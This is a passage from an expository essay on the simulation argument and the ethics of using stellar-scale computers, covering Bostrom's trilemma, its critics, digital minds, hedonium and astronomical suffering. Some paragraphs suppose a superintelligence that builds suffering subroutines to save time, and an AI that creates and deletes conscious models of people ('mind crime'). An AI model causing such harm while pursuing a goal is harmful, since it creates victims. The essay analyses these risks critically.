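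A cubic grid has preferred directions, because moving along an edge is different from moving along a diagonal. The difference would be greatest for particles with very short wavelengths, such as the most energetic cosmic rays, whose arrival directions might show a pattern reflecting the grid. Beane and colleagues also used the highest energies seen in cosmic rays to limit the spacing of any such grid to at most about 2 × 10^-27 m.

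The test assumes an early, crude simulation. Physicists already know how to adjust their equations to reduce the errors a grid causes, and Bostrom sees little reason to expect superintelligent simulators to use a cruder method. He also thinks covering the whole universe with an evenly spaced grid would be extremely wasteful. Failing to find a grid would therefore rule out very little. If physicists did find one, it would be a remarkable discovery about space, but they would still have to ask whether the grid was natural.

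### Simulations inside simulations

If simulated people build powerful computers, the original simulators have to run those computers too. One inner computer performing 10^42 operations per second would need about 10^15 times as much computing power as eight billion minds at 10^17 operations per second each. Bostrom suggests that simulators could prevent simulated people from building such machines, or end a simulation when it required too much computation.

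In the extreme case, a computer would simulate the whole universe it is part of, including itself. This seems impossible, because the computer can hold less information than that universe. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) finds no contradiction in simulating a universe that leaves out the computer running the simulation. But it argues that limits on prediction would prevent a simulation of part of the programmer's own universe from matching the original exactly.

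The physicist David Wolpert argued in 2024 that even complete self-simulation is mathematically possible. He relied on the logician Stephen Kleene's theorem that a program can use a full description of itself. If a universe follows computable laws and can contain a general-purpose computer, a program on that computer could calculate the universe's later state, including itself. It wouldn't need to store every detail at the start, because simple rules and a simple beginning can produce a very complicated world. But the theorem allows unlimited time and memory, which a civilisation with a finite supply of matter doesn't have. Wolpert's result therefore answers the objection that self-simulation is contradictory, but doesn't show that such a civilisation could carry it out.

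### The argument from undecidability

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Faizal, Krauss and colleagues claim that no computer of any size could simulate our universe. They start from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, as long as a computer could list the axioms. They argue that a complete theory of physics would have the same kind of gap, so there must be facts about the universe that no algorithm can determine. Since a simulation is an algorithm, they conclude that the universe can't be a simulation.

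The difficulty is that a computer can run a set of rules even when it can't prove everything about them. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), a comment on the paper, takes its title from this distinction. In the Game of Life, a cellular automaton invented by the mathematician John Conway, each square on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. No algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually die out. Yet any computer can work out each step from the last for as long as its memory lasts, so the undecidable question about the far future doesn't stop the simulation from running.

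Faizal, Krauss and colleagues would need to show that the next step in physics is itself uncomputable. Some theorists have described exotic spacetimes, such as the inside of a rotating black hole, that might allow computations no ordinary computer can finish. Vidal and colleagues note that such computations could count against a simulation or mean that advanced civilisations have much more powerful computers than we imagine. No experiment so far has required an uncomputable law to explain it. Even if such a law existed, a simulator that invented details on demand would have to supply only the measurements people made. Those measurements form a finite list of numbers, and a program can print any such list.

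## The argument that we may be living in a simulation

A civilisation with a computer around its star would have enough computing power to simulate its own past many times. If many civilisations did so, most people with experiences like ours would be living in simulations, and we might be among them. Hans Moravec reached this conclusion in his essay "Pigs in Cyberspace" in the early 1990s. He expected the minds of the far future to replay human history repeatedly, even if they devoted only a tiny part of their energy to it, and he thought the present was almost certainly one of the replays. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that life in a perfect simulation of our universe would feel exactly like life in the original, so we can't know which we are in.

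### Bostrom's three alternatives

In 2003 Bostrom turned the idea into a more careful argument. He calls a civilisation "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that physics allows, including computers that can run ancestor simulations. He argues that at least one of these three propositions is true:

1. The share of human-level civilisations that become posthuman is very close to zero.
2. The share of posthuman civilisations interested in simulating their own history, or variations on it, is very close to zero.
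3. The share of people with our kind of experiences who live in simulations is very close to one.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that we are simulated. On *The Simulation Argument*, his website on the debate, he writes that we lack grounds for ruling out any of the three possibilities. Many summaries miss this. Vidal and colleagues, for instance, present the argument as showing that any conscious being is far more likely to be simulated than not. Bostrom encouraged the confusion with a 2003 magazine article, also titled *The Simulation Argument*, which he subtitled "Why the Probability that You Are Living in a Matrix is Quite High".

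### The share of simulated people

Let p be the share of human-level civilisations that become posthuman, q the share of those that run ancestor simulations, and N the average number each of them runs. Let H be the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. For every human-level civilisation there are then, on average, H unsimulated people and pqNH simulated ones. The simulated share is

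f = pqNH / (pqNH + H) = pqN / (pqN + 1)

Suppose that one civilisation in a thousand matures and runs simulations, so pq = 0.001.

| N | pqN | f |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 10^6 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Bostrom expects N to be enormous because each simulation would use so little of the available computing power. His planet-sized computer could simulate every human mind in history in 15 microseconds, so it could run the minds of a million ancestor simulations in 15 seconds. When N is a million, f is below 1 per cent only if pq is below about one in 100 million.

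Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, found a mistake in this formula. H cancels only if civilisations that run simulations have had about as many people, on average, as those that don't. In a universe with two civilisations, one might die out after 10^17 people have lived in it, while the other becomes posthuman after 10^11 people and simulates its history 1,000 times. The formula would give f = 99.8 per cent, but only 10^14 people would be simulated, so the true figure would be 0.1 per cent.

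They offer two repairs. The first assumes that the populations don't differ by an astronomical factor. The factor of a million in this example would require 20 billion people to be alive at any time for about 100 million years, and they think a species would either die out or mature long before then. The second relies on an N large enough to outweigh the difference. If the second civilisation had run 10^10 simulations, f would be 99.99 per cent.

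The second repair counts only people at a particular point in history. For example, it could count only the person whose birth was the billionth closest to the invention of a processor that runs at a million cycles per second. Each history contains at most one such person, so the size of the population no longer matters. Wehr (2017) claims in an unpublished draft that both repairs contain errors and that the corrected arguments are much less impressive.

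### Could a simulated person be one of us?

Concluding from the three alternatives that we are probably simulated requires further assumptions. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) lists five that would be enough: conscious minds can be simulated, technology keeps advancing, many advanced civilisations survive, many of them want to run simulations, and our confidence that we are simulated should match the proportion of minds like ours that are simulated.

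If the first assumption is false, f is zero however many simulations there are. *Universe creation on a computer* rejects that assumption, arguing that simulating a physical system doesn't create one, so nobody could live inside a digital simulation. Bostrom assumes that a computer could be conscious if it ran the right processes, which remains disputed. His website describes a paper, "Innocence Lost", which argues that our lives might well be simulated even if computers can't be conscious. Biological brains could, for example, be connected to a virtual world.

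### From a share to a belief

Bostrom says that if 99.9 per cent of people with experiences like ours are simulated, we should be 99.9 per cent confident that we are simulated, unless we have other relevant information. He compares this to having a gene with no noticeable effects. Someone who knows only that 60 per cent of people have the gene should be 60 per cent confident of having it.

In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), Weatherson accepts for the sake of argument that most people will be simulated but rejects this last step. He imagines a woman who stubbed her toe last night while watching baseball, drinking beer and thinking about Bostrom's paper. She is almost certainly the only person who has ever had exactly that experience. Weatherson invents the word "suman" for anyone who is either a human who had the experience or a simulated person who didn't, so nearly all simulated people are sumans.

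If 90 per cent of people are simulated, the woman should be about 90 per cent confident that she is simulated and, by the same rule, at least 85 per cent confident that she is a suman. Together, these figures imply at least 75 per cent confidence that she is both. But a simulated suman hasn't had the experience of stubbing her toe, which the woman remembers having.

Bostrom replied that Weatherson had misread the principle, which applies only when a person has no information about which group they belong to. He said the woman's sore toe clearly bears on whether she is a suman. Weatherson had anticipated this defence and asked why her experiences should bear on whether she is a suman but not on whether she is human. We may have no reason to think that a stubbed toe is more common among humans than among simulated people, but Bostrom needs a reason to think it is equally common in both groups.

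Weatherson also questions whether simulated people would have the same evidence as us. On some theories of knowledge, a person who sees a dagger has different evidence from someone who only seems to see one, even if neither can tell the difference. Having eyes might count as evidence of being human. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects this sort of contrast in *Reality+* (2022), arguing that virtual reality is genuine reality, so people in a sufficiently rich simulation would have real eyes, ultimately made of computation.

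Chalmers's answer works less well for distant things. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, points out that our universe appears to be vast and mostly lifeless, whereas a simulator would probably save resources by faking the empty parts. If we know that the universe is vast, we have evidence against being simulated, but Thomas doubts that we know this. If most people to whom the universe looks vast are looking at a fake, we can't tell from the appearance alone whether ours is vast.

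Another difficulty is how similar the people being counted must be. *Philosophy in the Newspapers* argues that the most plausible version of Bostrom's principle covers only people whose experiences are indistinguishable from one's own. There may be no other such people. An unsimulated person would then be the only member of the group, and the simulated share would be zero. A broader group can include the many simulated people Bostrom's argument needs, but he then has to explain why the differences between its members don't matter.

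Counting observers can also lead to strange conclusions. Some theories of cosmology predict that random fluctuations in the far future will produce vast numbers of short-lived conscious brains, called Boltzmann brains, with experiences like ours. These would outnumber even simulated people. According to Bostrom's website, Crawford takes this as a sign that the reasoning is flawed, while Bostrom thinks the reasoning is sound and the problem lies in the cosmology.

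### Betting on being simulated

Bostrom also defends the principle with an argument about bets. If nearly everyone is simulated, nearly everyone who bets that they aren't will lose. Schwitzgebel published a version of this defence in *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument* (2011), and a reader replied with the example of people who believe they are Napoleon. If they all bet on it, all but the real Napoleon will go broke, but it doesn't follow that he should doubt who he is.

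*Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) is the most thorough recent criticism of this kind of reasoning. Someone who wakes without an alarm doesn't know the time, but a physical process determined when they woke, so their guess should reflect how long people usually sleep. By contrast, when someone learns that they have an exact duplicate, both copies exist and no process determined which one they are, so a probability of being the original would not reflect any such process. Adlam concludes that it is rational to divide belief between the copies in any mathematically consistent way.

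In her view, a rule for betting only expresses what the bettor wants. For example, if 999 simulated people and one unsimulated person are exactly alike, and they want as many of themselves as possible to win, they should all bet that they are simulated. If they care only about what happens in the unsimulated world, perhaps because its future will last longer, they should all bet that they are unsimulated.

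Adlam's argument applies in full only to people whose experiences are exactly alike. A person whose experiences nobody else shares is uncertain about what kind of world they live in. Under her own distinction, this is ordinary uncertainty, and evidence can favour one answer. Her argument is therefore weaker against Bostrom's simulations, which include variations on history, than against a simulation full of exact duplicates.

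### Trusting evidence from inside

The argument relies on what we know about computers and physics. But if we are simulated, our physics might be nothing like the physics of the world that contains the computers. Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, accuses Bostrom of trusting our evidence about the limits of computing while doubting our evidence about our own bodies, without a good reason to treat them differently.

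A defender can reply that if we are simulated, Bostrom's third alternative is probably true anyway. If we aren't, our evidence about computing describes the real world, so the argument can use it. This reply supports the claim that at least one of the three alternatives is true, but it doesn't establish how likely the third is.

Thomas builds a stronger argument on the second case. Suppose that, if we are unsimulated, there is a 90 per cent chance that there are no simulated people like us and a 10 per cent chance that there are 100 for every unsimulated person. Being unsimulated in a world without simulations then gets nine points, and being unsimulated in a world with them gets one. Being simulated gets 100 points, because simulated people are 100 times as numerous in the second world. The odds that we are simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, even though a world with simulations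 seemed unlikely at first. In general, the odds are at least as high as the expected number of simulated people per unsimulated person, which is 10 in this example.

Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, reaches a much lower figure. He combines Bostrom's first two alternatives into the hypothesis that nobody runs such simulations, and gives it a starting probability of one half. The other half goes to the hypothesis that somebody does. If there are n simulated worlds under the second hypothesis, the probability that ours is unsimulated is

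1/2 + 1/(2(n + 1))

The probability that we are not simulated is 75 per cent if there is one simulated world and approaches 50 per cent as the number of simulated worlds grows, so we are never more likely to be simulated than not. The answer depends almost entirely on the starting probabilities. Someone who gave each of Bostrom's three alternatives a probability of one third would put the chance of being simulated at about one third. Kipping notes that the hypothesis that includes simulations is more complicated, which might justify giving it a starting probability below one half.

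The table applies both methods to Thomas's example.

| | No simulations exist | Simulations exist, we are unsimulated | Simulations exist, we are simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 8.2% | 0.9% | 90.9% |
| Kipping's method | 90% | 0.1% | 9.9% |

Thomas treats the 90 per cent as the chance that there are no simulations given that we are unsimulated, whereas in Kipping's method it is the chance that there are none before anyone considers which world is ours.

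Both choices have awkward consequences. Suppose Kipping's second hypothesis involves a million simulated worlds, and we learn that ours is unsimulated. By his method, the chance that anyone ever runs those simulations falls from one half to about one in a million, however easy the technology looks. Thomas's method avoids this, but it lets a remote possibility determine the result. A one-in-a-million chance of 10^12 simulated people for every unsimulated one would put the odds that we are simulated at a million to one.

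### Counting nested worlds

Bostrom's formula counts only the simulations run by unsimulated civilisations. Simulated civilisations might run their own, but this would bring f closer to one only if it increased the total number of simulated histories. The outermost computer has to run every layer, so if it can run a million histories in total, f is about the same whether they run side by side or inside one another.

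Nesting matters more for which level we would expect to be on. In Kipping's model, each level has less computing power than the one above, until the bottom level has too little to simulate conscious people. If every world above the bottom ran 100 simulations, about 99 per cent of all worlds would be at the bottom. The physicist Sean Carroll found this puzzling, because the argument assumes that worlds like ours can run such simulations but leads to the conclusion that ours probably can't. Kipping answers that people at the bottom could still build impressive simulations without conscious inhabitants, and so would have reason to think that simulating conscious people was possible.

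Many writers claim that if we ever ran an ancestor simulation, we would almost certainly be living in one. Kipping's model supports this. If the unsimulated world runs 100 simulations and each of those runs 100 more, then 101 of the 10,101 worlds run simulations, and 100 of those 101 are themselves simulated. Running our own would rule out the hypothesis that nobody runs simulations, and raise the probability that we are simulated from just under 50 per cent to 99 per cent.

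Thomas objects that the result depends on how common simulations within simulations are. If the owners of simulations never let simulated people run their own, only an unsimulated civilisation could run one, so if we ran one, that would prove we were unsimulated.

### Why the owners might abstain

Most of the uncertainty about the second alternative concerns what a mature civilisation would want to do with its computers. Bostrom suggests that posthuman civilisations might ban ancestor simulations because they consider it wrong to create people who suffer, or lose interest because they have better ways to learn about the past and enjoy themselves.

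The computing time alone probably wouldn't deter the owners of a Matrioshka brain if they had to simulate only minds and rough surroundings. If a convincing world required a whole planet in physical detail, Vazza's figures suggest that N would be close to zero in a universe like ours. Even a little computing time could matter to an agent with a single open-ended goal. A machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would be reluctant to spend 15 microseconds on human history, but it might still simulate civilisations like ours if it could learn something useful from them, such as how rival superintelligences tend to arise.

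The number of simulations also depends heavily on how many independent owners the computers have. A superintelligence that controlled all the computers in its region could simply choose not to run any. In a civilisation of a billion people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of privately running a simulation, there would be about a thousand simulations unless somebody enforced a ban.

In *The simulation argument reconsidered*, Harris concludes that mature civilisations avoid running simulations out of self-preservation, which would make Bostrom's second alternative true. The argument builds on the philosopher Preston Greene's warning that if a simulated civilisation starts running simulations, its owners might shut it down, because endless layers could overload the outermost computer. A mature civilisation that can't be sure it is unsimulated therefore has a reason not to run any.

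Bostrom answers on his website that almost all civilisations would have to abstain. Most people like us could still be simulated if a tiny fraction of civilisations valued simulations more than their own safety, or if a few individuals ran simulations against everyone else's interests. The motive also weakens as more civilisations abstain. If they all did, nobody would be simulated and there would be no owners to fear, although no civilisation could check this for itself.

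### Running out of resources

Jenkins predicted that owners will end their simulations when the people inside are about to run simulations of their own. He expected us to reach that point around 2050 and concluded that planning beyond then is futile. This assumes that the owners have no better option, but they could make the inner projects fail or run the whole simulation more slowly.

The inhabitants of a simulation wouldn't notice if it slowed down, or even paused for a thousand years, though they might notice a loss of detail. If the owners switched off the computer, the inhabitants would have no warning and wouldn't experience a gradual decline.

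The number of simulated years that the owners' energy can power is therefore what matters to the inhabitants. Running the computers colder and slower, as in Dyson's plan for endless thought, would make the energy last longer, but it would still run out in a universe with a fixed lowest temperature. If the simulated people built ever larger computers, they would use up the energy faster and give owners short of resources a reason to end the simulation sooner.

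*Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) describes the physicist Markus Müller's theory that switching off a simulation doesn't generally end its inhabitants' experience from their own point of view. Müller takes a person's present state of information as basic and treats the machine that represents it as secondary. The prediction depends entirely on his theory, and nothing in ordinary physics or computer science supports it.

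Writers also disagree about whether the possibility that we are simulated should affect how people live. Hanson advises anyone who might be simulated to live more for today, be entertaining and stay close to famous people, because a simulation's owners may remove dull characters first to save computing power. Bostrom thinks the possibility has fairly little practical importance for now but could matter more as the analysis improves. Aaronson, in *On whether we’re living in a simulation*, asks whether we could ever learn more about the simulation from facts about the world, and sees little reason to worry about the question if we couldn't. Vidal and colleagues suggest looking for rounding errors and resource-saving shortcuts in physics. Greene advises against such experiments, because if the owners needed us not to know, they might end the simulation if we found out.

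## Whether such an end state would be good

A civilisation might refuse to simulate its own past because the people in the simulation would suffer. The same concern applies to anything else a Matrioshka brain might run. Most moral views would rank these machines very differently depending on what they ran, even if each were made from the same planets and drew the Sun's full 3.8 × 10^26 W. One might run digital minds with friends, projects and long, happy lives. Another might be hedonium, a third might run minds in constant pain, and a fourth might calculate digits of pi without anyone experiencing anything.

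| What runs | If only pleasure and pain count | If only preventing suffering counts | If friendship, knowledge and variety count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing minds | very good | fine if nobody suffers | best |
| Hedonium | best | fine | mostly a waste |
| Suffering minds | worst | worst | worst |
| Unfelt computation | worthless | fine | mostly a waste |

EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits the researcher Carl Shulman with introducing the word "hedonium" in 2012. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how an AI might make hedonium efficiently. It could simulate only the brain's reward circuitry, leave out memory and language, replace repeated calculations with a table of stored answers, and let many minds share most of their machinery. Each shortcut yields more pleasure per joule only if the AI has the right theory of pleasure. If feeling pleasure requires some of what the AI left out,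 the resulting machine would feel none.

### The case for filling the machine with minds

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated what humanity loses by not using the stars yet. He took 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, and Bradbury's figure of 10^42 operations per second for each star. At 10^17 operations per second per brain, they could support

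10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38 minds

at once. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay loses 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. The loss would still exceed 10^13 lives a second if only biological humans counted, with ten billion living around each star.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though the cost of delay seems to favour building as fast as possible. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, raising the chance of ever reaching them by one percentage point is worth ten million years of use. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that writers often use his phrase for the cost of never expanding, although he coined it for the cost of delay.

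The argument works for any good, not only pleasure, whose total keeps growing as lives are added, provided that future lives count about as much as present ones. Even if variety matters and eventually runs out, the conclusion holds as long as some other large part of value keeps growing. Bostrom also assumes that the lives would be worth living, which he calls a weak assumption.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could get much more well-being than humans from the same resources. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of life. Fast hardware could also fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

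Digital minds might feel better, too. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, but no single meal can gain it nearly as many, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. A designer could remove that imbalance. On theories that equate well-being with getting what one wants, a designer could also ensure well-being by making minds that want only something trivial, such as the existence of at least fourteen stars.

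The best size for a mind depends on how well-being grows with cost. Suppose a mind that costs c has well-being proportional to c^a. A budget B buys B/c such minds, with a total well-being proportional to

(B/c) × c^a = B × c^(a−1)

Suppose a mind's value is proportional to its size raised to the power a. With fixed resources, total value is then greatest with vast numbers of tiny minds if a is less than 1, and with one enormous mind if a is more than 1. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were best.

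### People who might never exist

All of this gives a reason for building only if creating a happy person is good in itself. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality is about making existing people happy rather than adding more happy people. On a strict version of his view, leaving a galaxy empty wrongs nobody, and creating digital minds would be wrong if it harmed people who already exist.

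The strict version implies that we have no reason to protect distant future generations from climate change. Climate policy affects who meets whom and therefore who is born, so most people of the distant future would not exist under a different policy and could not say it would have made them better off. Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject a view with this implication. A more moderate view could give existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else.

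Some philosophers treat miserable lives as a reason against creating people but don't treat happy lives as a reason to create them. If one in a million of the 10^25 minds in a machine around a star were miserable, these philosophers would count those 10^19 lives against the machine and nothing in its favour. Others want the future's total well-being to be at least above zero, so they would create happy minds to offset miserable ones.

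Narveson's view doesn't necessarily rule out expansion either. Bostrom argues that some people alive today might survive long enough to share the benefits, and that it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1 per cent. If extra resources kept improving their lives, even a 1 per cent chance could be very valuable. But they would have to live until then, so speed would matter as well as safety.

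### Fairness, variety and nature

Digital minds could also make ordinary rules of fairness disastrous for humans. If a trillion of them shared a basic income equally with eight billion people, each person's payment would fall to less than a hundredth of its former value. With one vote each, the digital minds would hold 99 per cent of the votes. Shulman and Bostrom suggest rules that people might accept if they could copy themselves at will. For instance, anyone who makes copies might have to share one vote with them, or set aside enough money to support them.

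*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the original paper blurs the case where one mind might gain more from a resource than any human could with the case where many ordinary minds might gain more between them. The difference matters to anyone who thinks no number of small claims should override one person's claim to stay alive.

LessWrong's entry on hedonium says that some people welcome the prospect, while others find it so unattractive that they conclude happiness can't be all that matters. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* defends hedonium by pointing out that people rarely complain of sexual ecstasy lasting too long. But wanting a pleasure to last longer doesn't show that someone would give up everything else for it.

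The value of such an end state may also depend on whether identical copies of a mind add more experience. Bostrom argued in "Quantity of Experience" (2006) that two brains in exactly the same state contain twice as much experience as one. If he is wrong, a solar system of identical blissful circuits might be worth no more than a single circuit.

Those who value nature for its own sake would object to all four machines, because building any of them destroys planets. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last person on Earth destroying every other living thing before dying. Many people think this would be wrong even though no human would be left to miss anything. The example supports protecting living worlds more than lifeless ones such as Mercury. However, Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, opposes seeding other planets with life, because nature contains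 so much suffering.

### Whether anyone would be there

Functionalists believe that a system is conscious if its parts play the same roles as those of a conscious brain, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers supports this by imagining a surgeon who replaces someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the person lost their experience, it would either vanish at some particular neuron or fade while they sincerely insisted that nothing was different. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the experience would survive.

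The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program isn't enough to produce a mind. He imagined himself in a room, following a rulebook to answer questions written in Chinese, a language he didn't understand. His answers would be perfect, but he still wouldn't understand the Chinese, and he thought the same was true of a computer running a program. In his view, minds come from the biological powers of brains, and simulating those powers doesn't produce a mind, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. This is a good answer if consciousness is a kind of computation, which Searle denied.

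Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, ties consciousness to physical structure. It measures how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. Tononi and his colleagues argue that an ordinary computer scores close to zero even when it simulates a brain perfectly, because its circuits are not connected as the brain's are. A large experiment published in *Nature* in 2025 tested the theory against a rival, and the results challenged both. The experiment tested predictions about human brain activity, so it did not settle the claim about computers.

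Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a simple grid of logic gates could score very highly on integrated information theory's measure of consciousness while doing nothing intelligent, and Tononi, who proposed the theory, accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Margolus's crystal of identical cells, a design for computronium, is also a grid. If it scored highly, it might be conscious whatever program it ran, and its owners couldn't learn from the program what it felt.

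The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, published online in 2025, that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He considers conscious AI unlikely on present trends but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things. One of his examples, described in Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, is that some neurons interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to include metabolism. That would also make Chalmers's replacement chips much harder to build. A functionalist can answer that the simulation just needs more computing, so Seth has to show that simulated metabolism would not be enough for consciousness.

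In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner thinks Seth's approach deserves a place in the science of AI consciousness but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, goes further and calls it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what a conscious system could be made of.

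| View | A happy person simulated on ordinary chips | What the builders would need |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | conscious | the right program |
| Searle | not conscious | the causal powers of a brain |
| Integrated information theory | not conscious, or barely | the right physical connections |
| Seth | probably not conscious | something more like a living thing |

If Searle or Seth is right, a Matrioshka brain made of ordinary chips would be the fourth machine, however happy its inhabitants claimed to be. The Sun's output could still in principle power 1.9 × 10^25 living human brains, at about 20 W each, if turning sunlight into food wasted nothing. Bostrom's figures give 10^25 digital minds per star, about half as many. Computers near the Landauer limit could run far more, and software is much easier to copy than tissue.

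Bennett's method of reversible computing runs each program forwards and then backwards, so functionalists would have to decide whether a mind has its experiences again in reverse. Aaronson has speculated that consciousness requires a system to leave irreversible traces in its surroundings. If so, the most energy-efficient machine might support little or no consciousness.

### Suffering on a cosmic scale

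Tomasik estimates a 70 per cent or so chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents, without counting happiness. Scientists might simulate evolution on countless planets, including all the animals that die young. Rival AIs might simulate wars in detail before fighting them. Matrioshka brains might also run "suffering subroutines", small programs that learn from something like pain and are kept by their owners because they work well. Even a paperclip maximiser might use them to run its factories.

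He also considers whether humans should expand to keep crueller aliens from doing so. For illustration, he scores alien colonisation at −1 and colonisation under human values at −0.5, with a 50 per cent chance that humans lose control and do as badly as the aliens. Expansion from Earth then has an expected score of

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75

so it reduces suffering only if the chance of aliens colonising the region later is above 75 per cent. The scores are guesses, but they show that being kinder than the aliens isn't enough.

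Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, use "s-risk" for the risk of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. They point out that good intentions could increase this risk. A superintelligence that took Bostrom's estimate of the losses from delay literally might build its colonising robots with subroutines that can suffer if designing painless ones would take longer. They add that a superintelligence that controlled the whole region could also prevent such suffering.

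Bostrom calls moral harm inside an AI's own computations "mind crime". An AI trying to predict people might model them in such detail that the models were conscious, then delete them when it had its answer. The Alignment Forum's entry on the subject notes that a model wouldn't have to be an exact copy of anyone, or even feel the same as the original, to be a person. The AI might also model many versions of each human, so the number of victims could far exceed the human population.

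Yudkowsky proposed a test that would identify some programs as definitely not people and return "don't know" for the rest. A test that always returned "don't know" would be safe but useless, since the AI needs to be allowed to run some good models of humans. Asking the AI to devise a better test might be dangerous, because it could simulate people while working out what they would count as a person.

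Most civilisations would presumably prefer happiness to misery, so they may produce more of it. Shulman (2012) argues in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* that a joule could produce about as much of one as of the other. Suppose a civilisation spends 1 per cent of its energy on hedonium and its enemies or sadists spend 0.1 per cent on "dolorium", matter arranged to produce the most pain. There would then be ten times as much pleasure as pain, but anyone who gave pain more than ten times the weight of pleasure would still judge the total to be bad. Knutsson replies that comparing efficiency per joule leaves out the resources needed to make the hardware, which might be lower for pain.

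### The worth of a simulated life

Even a happy, conscious mind might seem to lack something if its world is a simulation. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse, because they want to write a novel or make a friend, not just to feel as though they had.

Chalmers argues in *Reality+* that life in a virtual world can be as meaningful as life outside one. Nozick's experience machine plays experiences chosen in advance, whereas people in a rich simulation could make their own choices, and their friends could be other conscious people. A novel written there would be a real novel. On this view, people in such a simulation would lose nothing merely because their world was digital.

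Other philosophers deny that virtual things are real in this way. Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman argue that they are fictions, like props in a game of make-believe. This objection is strongest for virtual mountains and money and weakest for friendship between conscious minds, who are real even if the café they meet in is not. Nozick's case also assumes that someone gives up an existing life to enter the machine, but a mind that began there would have no earlier life to give up.

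A more serious drawback is that the inhabitants would depend on the simulation's owners, who could rewrite their memories, deceive them about their past or switch them off without warning. Chalmers's argument shows that such lives could be good, but the owners might not let them stay that way.

### Dividing the universe

People who disagree about whether such an end state would be good might still agree to share resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to the digital minds that benefit most, and giving 99.99 per cent to those minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. For a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of well-being, the split is 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that by ordinary human values it might be at least 90 per cent as good as humans keeping everything, because the human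 share would be so large. Just 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output is about two billion times the power humanity used in 2015.

Suppose someone thinks each side is equally likely to be right, and scores each side's favourite outcome as 1 and its least favourite as 0. Either extreme has an expected score of 0.5, while the split scores about 0.95.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a similar bargain on a larger scale. If morality required converting everything to hedonium, he would be inclined to reserve the Milky Way for humans, animals and their descendants and convert only the other galaxies. He thought this was consistent with placing great weight on morality. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objects that the other galaxies would be converted either way, so only the Milky Way matters to the choice. Reserving it might mean 10^24 thriving beings instead of 10^45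 even happier ones. He compares Bostrom's reasoning to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive, though he admits that he also would prefer to keep the reserve.

The objection succeeds against a total utilitarian who is certain of the theory, since the sacrifice is enormous in absolute terms. It is weaker against someone who is unsure which theory is right, or who needs the agreement of people with other values. The score of 0.95 depends on measuring each side's loss as a fraction of what it could have had. A utilitarian who counted lives instead would give the reserve almost no weight.

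Tomasik wants a bargain too, because he thinks people whose priority is preventing suffering have little chance of stopping colonisation. They could accept expansion in return for safeguards against cruel simulations and suffering subroutines. Shulman and Bostrom likewise suggest that any settlement should include measures against extreme suffering, even if these leave humans somewhat worse off.

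Any such agreement would have to last after digital minds outnumbered and outthought the humans it protected. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the agreement. They think this could be defensible, much as societies support minorities whose care is expensive, but they ask whether it is acceptable to design someone to consent. Many people would object to parents who engineered respect for existing institutions into a child's genes, even though parents already teach children that respect.
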